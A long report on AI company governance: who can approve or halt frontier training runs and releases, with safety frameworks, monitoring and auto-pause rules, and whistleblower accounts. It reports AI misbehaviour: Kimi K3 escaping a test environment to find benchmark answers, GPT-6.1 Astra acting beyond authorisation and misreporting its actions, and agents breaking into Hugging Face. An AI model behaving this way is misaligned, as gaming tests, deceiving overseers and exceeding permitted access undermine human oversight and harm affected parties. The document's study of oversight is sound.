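The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees the company's safety practices in development and deployment. It can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a model's release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which gives only the full board the power to reverse decisions. The SSC's power is close to a full veto over releases, since the chief executive has no right to override it.

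The SSC's power over training is less clear. The terms mention halting only a release. The committee could still argue that they allow it to order a pause in training, because its oversight covers development and pausing a run is one way to reduce risk. If management disputed the order, the committee could turn to the Foundation's board, which can replace the company's directors. As at Anthropic, that would be a slow way to stop a run already in progress.

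The people who would have to act may also sit on the company's board, in which case they would be reviewing decisions by a company they help to run. The terms bar the SSC's chair from the company's board, though the chair may observe its meetings. They also gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the chair, who don't sit on the company's board. All the other directors can serve on both boards.

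Neither attorney general gained a right to approve a training run or to stop one.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

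The newer document covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. But it has less to do with training, because its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight.

The difference is clearest for the most dangerous models. This framework's top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but it does not require OpenAI to halt development. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. A model whose risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". The framework does not specify who gives this approval, and it refers readers to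 Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

The SSC now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The board that can reverse leadership's decisions under Appendix B is therefore most naturally read as the Foundation's too, although the appendix was worded before the split.

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most powerful models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code of practice. Its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, and OpenAI must present material changes to the framework both to them and to the SSC. The framework gives the Irish directors no express power to block a model. They could perhaps refuse to offer one in Europe, but the framework gives them no say over a training run in the United States.

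### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

OpenAI published its most detailed proposals for training on September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that a structured set of safety documents "should be required" before a team continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on such arguments. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability and are harder to make rigorous arguments about.

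卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documents should cover:

- **Alignment training.** The team should check its training data, both automatically and by hand, and improve the graders that score the model's attempts. It should find and repair tasks on which a model can score well by cheating. It should also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.
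- **Containment.** The team should secure both the closed environment in which the model works and the computers that host it, and have testers attack them repeatedly. It should keep tamper-proof records of what models do in reinforcement learning, testing and internal use.
- **Monitoring.** The monitoring system should catch as much as possible of the misbehaviour that OpenAI already knows about. Urgent alerts should have a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges one in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

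The automatic pause would reverse the usual default, since a run with an urgent alert would stop unless somebody responded.

Once the team has written its safety case, a colleague should look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk independently and present both in a dissent report. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to several senior leaders: the head or a vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run. The SSC should have access to the documents, and auditors should have enough access to check their claims. OpenAI should also have a plan for pausing every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

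For training, this would be a large improvement on the Preparedness Framework. It would apply below the Critical threshold, and the people in charge of a run would have to show that it was safe enough, instead of leaving others to show that it was dangerous. The dissent report is also a good idea, because a team that wants to continue is poorly suited to finding the flaws in its own case.

The vetoes may be weaker than they sound. Two of the three posts are in research, and the senior research leaders responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026), their performance reviews should reflect this, which gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously. But a leader could still end up reviewing the safety case for their own run. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive also still makes all final decisions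 on the risks it covers. Unless OpenAI changes that rule, a reviewer's refusal would hold only as long as the chief executive respected it.

The proposals were not binding when OpenAI published them. The company called them initial guidelines and expected them to change. 卜 presents them as requirements, but 杨 keeps "should", which is closer to OpenAI's wording. OpenAI was already putting them into practice internally and working on a framework to codify them, but no published version of that framework is known as of early December 2026. OpenAI may follow the guidelines strictly in private, but skipping a dissent report or overruling a reviewer would not break any rule it has published.

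### Approvals from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The table shows who approves each step under the two frameworks, the attorneys general's terms and the September guidelines. The first two rows both cover research because OpenAI treats pretraining and reinforcement learning differently.

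| Step | Who approves it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Launching pretraining | Nobody named, unless OpenAI forecasts a Critical model | The board, through its general authority over management |
| Continuing frontier reinforcement learning | Under the non-binding guidelines, senior leaders in research and safety and the chief scientist | Each of those leaders, if OpenAI follows the guidelines; at Critical, the framework itself calls for a halt |
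| Moving to internal deployment | For agents that substantially extend the frontier, the chief executive or a designee, after advice from the SAG | The board |
| Releasing the model | The chief executive or a designee, after advice from the SAG | The SSC or the board |

Pretraining has the fewest written controls, partly because a model in pretraining does not yet use tools or act on its own. But during pretraining OpenAI also commits a large block of compute and creates weights that someone could steal. A safety case written before reinforcement learning could help prevent harm a model might do while practising tasks, but it would come too late to affect the decision to build the model. Under the published rules, OpenAI's research leaders can launch a pretraining run without asking the SAG or telling the SSC, as long as nobody has forecast that the model will reach Critical.

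## Who decides at Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceX and the Chinese developers?

Meta names two officials who decide how dangerous a model is and whether work on it can continue. Google leaves risk decisions to an internal body that it doesn't name, and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, doesn't identify anyone. Microsoft and Amazon put senior executives in charge of release. Chinese developers publish less about their procedures, although Moonshot has given an unusually clear account of a safety decision about training data. As at OpenAI, most of the rules at these companies govern release, and the few that cover training leave a lot to management's judgment.

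### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the Google division that builds the Gemini models. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could help cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and automated AI research. The new version also adds lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

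Google staff look for early warnings that a model is nearing a critical level. If it reaches an alert threshold, set slightly below that level, they work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If it reaches the critical level, they write a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google requires this approval before an external release. For models that could automate AI research or undermine human control, it also requires approval before high-risk internal use, such as building the company's own security systems.

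The framework doesn't specify whether this governance function is a committee or one executive, who appoints its members, or whether anyone can overrule it. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment. Google DeepMind (2025) was more specific in version 2.0, which named its AGI Safety Council as an example of a body that would review response plans. The current version doesn't mention the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, though the unnamed "corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework might include it.

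Google's rules for training are much weaker than its rules for release. When a model reaches a critical level, Google can keep developing it without the safeguards against misuse or misalignment that a release would require. The only condition is adequate security for the model's weights.

For example, suppose a checkpoint could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework recommends protecting such a model at the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. But Google can continue with less protection if it judges that adequate, perhaps because other developers protect similar models to the same level. Google can also proceed if it decides the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The governance function's approval covers deployment, so it's unclear who would make these judgments about training.

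Version 3.1 of Google's framework doesn't explicitly require the company to stop a training run. If Google found the security inadequate, the model would no longer meet the conditions for further development, which amounts to a pause, but the framework doesn't make anyone responsible for declaring one. It requires a full assessment of dangerous abilities only before a new model's first external release, with lighter checks on later versions after each round of post-training. Google doesn't need a forecast or an approval under the framework to start pretraining.

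Google can also count its rivals' weaker safeguards in favour of a release, because its own model would then add little risk. This is one of several ordinary considerations at Google, whereas at Anthropic the board and the trust must approve such an argument if it plays a major role.

### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on April 8, 2026, is much clearer about who decides. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate each frontier model "Critical", "High", or "Moderate or lower", based on tests of the model before it has any safeguards. The director runs the assessments and works under the Chief AI Officer. One passage lets either official approve a deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the director probably can't release a model alone. The framework doesn't state any right for the director to stop the Chief AI Officer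 from releasing one.

The board oversees Meta's compliance with its own rules and with regulation, but has no vote on individual models. The framework doesn't mention the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of shareholder votes. He could replace the directors, and could presumably overrule or replace either official.

Before training each frontier model, Meta requires staff to write down the abilities they expect, the compute they expect to need and how they plan to deploy the model. They then choose comparable models, from Meta or elsewhere, and use them to judge whether the new one is developing as expected. Surprising results lead to more tests. This is useful, but the framework doesn't require anyone to approve the forecast before launch.

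A model can reach Critical in two ways:

- Further development could itself "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, for example while the model is still training.
- Deployment could make possible an attack that nobody could carry out without the model, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough under its current release plan.

In the second case, Meta might be able to change the plan instead of stopping work. A model too dangerous to publish as open weights might be acceptable as a service that Meta controls.

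In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached Critical and the company couldn't mitigate the risk. The 2026 version replaced the label "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old promise already depended on whether Meta could mitigate the risk, and the new text still forbids further development until Meta has completed its risk assessments and put tested safeguards in place. Meta also widened the definition of Critical. The old definition required that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which is a stricter test than substantially contributing to one.

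The conditions for resuming are less satisfactory because the main text and the summary table differ. The main text requires safeguards to bring the risk down to Moderate or lower, but the summary table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". Somebody who wanted to continue a run could rely on this vaguer wording.

The evidence required for a Critical rating is also vague. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten tries at each. If it succeeds at least 75% of the time in any category, testers move on to realistic attacks, such as breaking into a company's network without setting off standard alarms. A model that reliably succeeds at these is rated High. No score makes a model Critical, so the two officials have to judge whether continuing to develop it is dangerous in itself. For chemical and biological weapons, they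 consider whether someone could steal the weights, how staff use the model and what it could do on its own.

Meta's tests for loss of control begin with software tasks that take a professional at least two hours. Current frontier models can handle much longer tasks, so this test no longer separates ordinary models from dangerous ones. The next tests are whether a model can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta, or whether AI progress has accelerated substantially. Meta suggests counting progress as substantially faster if, in several fields, models take six months or less to reach the top scores on at least two recent benchmarks. That evidence could easily arrive after a three-month training run had ended.

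Meta's framework has no provision for exceptions or for lowering safeguards because a rival has done so. But it requires Meta to protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The same two officials also assign the rating, judge the safeguards and confirm changes to the framework, so they wouldn't need an exception if they decided that a model wasn't Critical.

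### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on deploying a model with dangerous abilities to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to people they choose. Staff have to show them that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The board has general oversight. Microsoft looks for early signs of dangerous abilities during and after pretraining, and promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. This promise is broader than Google's, which is limited to the security of the weights. But Microsoft decides what is sufficient, and the framework doesn't set a test result that would force a pause.

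At Amazon, the staff who test a model report dangerous results to senior leaders, who approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Amazon's policy had conditions for halting deployment but not development. Amazon could therefore finish training a model that its policy barred it from releasing.

xAI, the developer of Grok, had the same gap in 2025 but has since closed it, at least on paper. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026. In a framework that took effect on June 30, xAI (2026) promised to proceed with development only if it had determined that the model's risks were acceptable. The wording closely follows the European Union's code of practice, which xAI cites.

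This rule would be strong, but nobody outside xAI can tell when it applies. The framework refers to risk tiers without giving scores for them, and it doesn't name the person who decides whether a risk is acceptable. The possible responses it lists are limiting who can use the model, adding controls for some users and repeating the assessment, none of which would stop a training run. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, so several runs could take place between two assessments. It may also run smaller evaluations, for example when it releases a new version or has a serious incident, but it doesn't commit to them.

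The framework also doesn't mention SpaceX. It gives no role to the parent company's board or to Musk, who controls SpaceX and is the person most likely to settle a dispute about a large training run.

### Labs inside larger companies

Anthropic and OpenAI exist mainly to build and sell AI models. Google DeepMind is one division of a company that also runs a search engine, a video site and a cloud business. The parent company's executives decide how many chips go to DeepMind and how many go to other uses. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent computing capacity to Anthropic, so their executives may have to choose between training a model in-house and selling the same capacity to a rival. That choice can delay or shrink a training run without anyone considering whether the run is safe.

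A profitable parent company can also make it easier to delay a model. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, almost all of it from advertising and other established businesses, so it could delay a Gemini model for three months without needing new investors. Anthropic has large payments to make and depends on its models for the revenue. But Google may be under just as much pressure, because a rival's better AI threatens its search business.

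A division also has less independence. DeepMind spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more autonomy, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Google DeepMind has no trust or nonprofit parent that could elect directors to protect its safety mission. A head of the division who refused to start a training run would ultimately answer to Alphabet's management.

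Shareholders in a large company learn less about any one model. US companies have to disclose information that would matter to a reasonable investor, and a single training run may not qualify. A run costing about $1 billion would have been 1% of Alphabet's 2024 profit. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with other shared expenses, so investors can't see what a run cost. Anthropic's whole business, by contrast, depends on what its models can do and on what its safety policy requires, so it told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research.

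The difference became a public issue when SpaceX was preparing to sell shares. WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s IPO* describes a letter about it from several AI safety groups. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser and one of the people behind the letter, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board". He argued that this exposed SpaceX to more risk of lawsuits and regulation. Hedley runs a group that campaigns for better safety standards, so he isn't neutral. Still, xAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing who decides and on what evidence.

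### Chinese developers

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company safety policies didn't include one from a Chinese company. The closest equivalent came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which published a framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable dangers. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both. But companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba don't have to follow the framework.

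In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. These cover areas including safety teams, testing and data security, but don't establish who in each company can stop a training run. Zhipu AI also signed the voluntary international commitments made in Seoul that year, which include not developing a model if its risks can't be kept below an agreed threshold.

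The Chinese state has more direct power over release than over training. Under rules from 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules exempt research and development that doesn't lead to a public service in China. Officials can influence training informally through funding, access to computing centres and their relationships with executives, but outsiders rarely learn about it. Officials also have reasons to encourage larger models. Two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted it as an achievement for the city.

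The US government also affects these decisions, because its export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute". This forced it to concentrate on research and efficiency. A shortage of chips can rule out a training run that a company's own safety policy would have allowed.

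### Moonshot's decision on hacking data

Moonshot, a Beijing company, publishes the weights of its main models, so it can't withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't prevent the model from attempting cyberattacks, according to the US standards agency NIST. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. In August, K3 drew further scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

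For the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability itself. It removed data about cyberattacks from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming material. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company didn't want to publish the weights of a model that was better at hacking than the most capable existing models.

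Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts. In Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, this unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the 57.2-percentage-point gain that the new training would otherwise have produced, and the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

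The result looks better when judged by Moonshot's stated aim. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it. This argument about marginal risk has the usual weakness that if every developer aims to stay just below the most dangerous open model, their models can all become more dangerous together.

Moonshot made this choice before the training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, but probably not before pretraining. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses K3's base and differs mainly in its later training. Removing data at that stage can't erase what the base model has already learned, which may partly explain why the effect was modest. Another partial reason is probably that some skills carry over from ordinary programming. Other developers could train the open weights on hacking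 data and recover some of the lost ability.

The decision is still valuable evidence because Moonshot changed the model's training data, accepted a lower score and paid for a second version to measure the difference. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week before the announcement, but the published draft can't have prompted the decision because Moonshot must have chosen its data earlier. Moonshot hasn't said who made the decision or whether anyone in government was involved.

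In the table below, "not disclosed" means the company's framework omits the point. "None known" means no known public document settles it.

| Company | Who decides | Who advises or reviews | Board's role | Rules before or during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" for releases and high-risk internal use; **not disclosed** for training | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | **Not disclosed** | Adequate security for the weights of dangerous models |
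| Meta | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Research and product teams, other specialists and sometimes outside experts | General oversight of compliance | A forecast of abilities and compute; at Critical, no further development without tested safeguards |
| Microsoft (2025 framework) | Executive officers or their delegates, for release | Staff who assess the model | General oversight | Tests during pretraining; a pause if Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce a risk |
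| Amazon (2025 framework) | Senior leaders, for release | Staff who test the model | **None known** | No condition for halting development |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | **Not disclosed** | Legal and compliance reviewers, who check that xAI follows its framework | **Not disclosed** | Development continues only if xAI finds the risks acceptable |
| Moonshot | **None known** | **None known** | **None known** | No general rule known; it removed hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
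| DeepSeek and Alibaba | **None known** | **None known** | **None known** | General voluntary commitments; no rule for stopping a run known |

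## Can a safety team stop a training run?

A safety team at a leading AI company can argue against a training run but can rarely stop one on its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having a veto, because the officer must approve relevant training decisions, but the chief executive may be able to replace the officer. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, and a proposal to let the head of safety veto reinforcement learning runs isn't binding yet. In most disputes, safety staff therefore have to persuade the executives who want the run to go ahead.

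The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 shows why it matters whether a safety team can stop a project or only advise against it. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, because rubber seals might fail. Their managers overruled them, NASA launched, and a seal failed. The engineers had good evidence and presented it in time, but they could only advise. By contrast, licensed operators at US nuclear plants can shut down a reactor themselves if they believe it is unsafe.

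### What makes a power to stop effective

Shutting down the computers is the easy part of stopping a training run. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Jobs also stop automatically if the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet.

Deciding to stop takes much longer than stopping. OpenAI's monitoring system may take 30 minutes to raise an alert. Under the rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, if a model has probably breached a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

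This is a power to stop training over suspected breaches, and doubt counts as a reason to stop. It does not cover a judgment that a model is becoming too capable to train safely, and the safety team shares the decision with researchers.

Safety staff can object to a training run only if they can see what is happening in it. Before August, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and missed some other runs in which models used tools. 卜 reports that under the company's September guidelines, employees could request raw records and samples from a misaligned model during an investigation. That access would help after an incident, but to stop a run in time, safety staff need logs and checkpoints while training continues, and enough chips to test the checkpoints.

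A late answer from the safety team delays a training run if the launch software won't assign chips without the team's approval, but the run continues if safety staff have to send their objections to the research leadership. There is no known public description of a frontier company using software to enforce such approval for pretraining.

The people who judge the risks should also report to someone outside the team that wants the run. OpenAI's research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a company statement in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). That separates them from the research leadership up to Jain's level. Anthropic had less separation when Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, because he was also the chief science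 officer and had to judge the risks of research he helped to lead.

A veto offers little protection if management can dismiss the person who uses it. To guard against this, professional standards for internal auditors give the board a say in appointing and removing the chief auditor. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a similar rule for its safety leaders.

Whoever holds a veto can also be wrong. If a run costs $1 billion over three months, a two-week pause costs at most about $150 million, and less if the company uses the chips for something else. A company could therefore let its board overrule a veto but keep the run paused until the board decides.

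### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The evidence came from alignment tests. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two of them. One tested whether the model did only what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Jain also described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

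A model that both exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is worse than a model with only one of these faults. People can correct a model that exceeds its instructions if it reports this honestly, but they may not find out if it doesn't.

OpenAI has not made clear who took the decision, which would normally fall to the chief executive or a designee. The thresholds in its Preparedness Framework measure dangerous abilities, not honesty or obedience, so they may not have required OpenAI to shelve the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have halted the release, but it is not known to have done so.

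Jain's explanation suggests that the safety team's evidence influenced the decision. Executives may also have been especially cautious because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. It's hard to tell from one case how much the safety team could achieve if the chief executive disagreed.

OpenAI stopped this model at release, after it had paid for the training and created weights that someone could steal. To stop the training run, the safety team would have needed similar test results from an earlier checkpoint and the authority to act on them. The date when the bad results first appeared isn't public. After shelving this model, OpenAI kept working on the Astra models and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

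OpenAI still gave up a planned product, which is good evidence that alignment tests can affect a release. But OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the next model passed because it behaved better or because the company changed the standard.

### The compute promised to the Superalignment team

Insider accounts also help show how much power safety staff have. One of the earliest disputes was over OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, had as his main safety demand that OpenAI stop competing with any company that came closer to building advanced AI safely, and give its resources to that company. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a company, according to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation. Amodei was in a position to know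 about the negotiations, though he now runs a competitor to OpenAI.

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

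Leike knew what his team had asked for and received. Fortune soon reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing 20%. Sam Altman publicly replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. According to gentic.news, The New Yorker returned to the allegation in 2026.

OpenAI's promise could be read as a fifth of the computing capacity it had in July 2023. On that reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share of the total shrank. If OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its capacity every year, the team's 20 units would be 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two. But Leike left after ten months, when the share should still have been about 11%, so this reading doesn't explain a shortage as severe as Fortune's sources described.

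Outsiders can't settle the dispute without published figures. They have the same problem with Anthropic, which cancelled METR's planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. The Superalignment dispute shows how little a team can do with a promise it can't enforce, although it wasn't about stopping a particular training run.

### Why former employees stayed quiet

Also in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were most of what they owned.

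Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published documents that bore his signature and gave the company broad powers over former employees' shares. OpenAI removed the terms and told most former employees that it would not enforce them. The evidence here is among the strongest in these disputes, because it is documentary and OpenAI accepted that the terms existed.

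Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and expected to give up shares worth about $1.7 million as a result, though OpenAI later let him keep them.

That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and outside experts. They also asked companies to tolerate public warnings when other channels failed, but did not ask for a veto over training.

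As an example, Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board with OpenAI had approved it. Microsoft first disputed this but later confirmed it. Microsoft went around a safety review, but the case concerns early public use of a model that had already been trained.

When The Verge asked about safety criticisms that July, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record and that "rigorous debate is critical", according to a copy of the article on techyes. Other whistleblowers alleged that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising safety concerns. Improve the News's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns* presents the argument in OpenAI's defense that it already had strong protections for whistleblowers.

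Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, warned OpenAI's board that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. The official reason was that he had shared internal information with outsiders, which he considered normal practice at the time. He later argued that his warning to the board was one of the reasons, which OpenAI denied.

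The safety team lost other senior people. Aleksander Mądry led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks until July 2024, when the company moved him to another research job. OpenAI said at the time that he would continue to work on safety. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

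Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, left that October. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described him as a long-serving safety researcher. Brundage wrote that no frontier company, including OpenAI, was ready, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. He had a broad view of the company's plans, but his warning was about the whole field. OpenAI said it supported his decision to work independently.

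### The accounts from 2026

The clearest known case of executives overruling a safety warning at OpenAI came months before the Hugging Face break-in. Two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't doing enough to secure its models, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a Straits Times reprint of a New York Times investigation. Executives answered that tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

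These employees gave specific advice to people who could act on it, and later events supported their concern. But they were warning about the security of testing, and the deadline was for a release.

The response to the break-in did involve training. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI employees had to decide how to supervise an unreleased model and how quickly to resume training and testing after fixing only part of the problem. The group argues that OpenAI's commitments to two state attorneys general cover such decisions. It opposed OpenAI's restructuring and isn't neutral. Still, the decisions it lists show that staff may have to restart training before directors have had time to review an incident.

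In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon may have read Anthropic's full Risk Reports, since at least 200 employees must receive them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026), also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. Both seem to think future models could be extremely dangerous, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have stopped any particular run.

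David Robinson, who left OpenAI soon afterwards, had seen the evidence for many of its releases. He led transparency work on the safety team and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). In an October 3 essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from one launch to the next kept OpenAI from taking enough care. He thought a better culture mattered more than another rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

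Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI prepared for releases, but he would not necessarily have known how the research leadership decided to start a training run several months earlier.

Later that month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded to several allegations against them in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story about new model designs and write that Korbak and Balesni worked with outsiders within the norms of their jobs. They also write that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had failed to remove her access to an executive's account, and that she reported it within minutes.

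The letter gives only one side, and OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to protect confidential information. But Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. If the remaining staff can't tell what they are allowed to discuss with outside experts, some will stay silent. Korbak and colleagues report that this was already happening.

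The three researchers also warn that it is becoming harder to detect bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. They say companies should not adopt designs that make it harder still, which is one of the most direct public demands about what companies should train. Companies choose the design before pretraining, so a safety team with a veto only over release, or even over reinforcement learning, would be too late to influence it.

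In November, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that new internal models might be too powerful to use safely, and that managers put winning the race ahead of safety. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises the report. These concerns are not only about release, because the companies were already using the models.

### How far to trust these accounts

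People who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical employees. Satisfied employees have little reason to write essays about their employer, and journalists have little reason to interview them. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a large collection of complaints about OpenAI, but the complaints may not come from independent witnesses.

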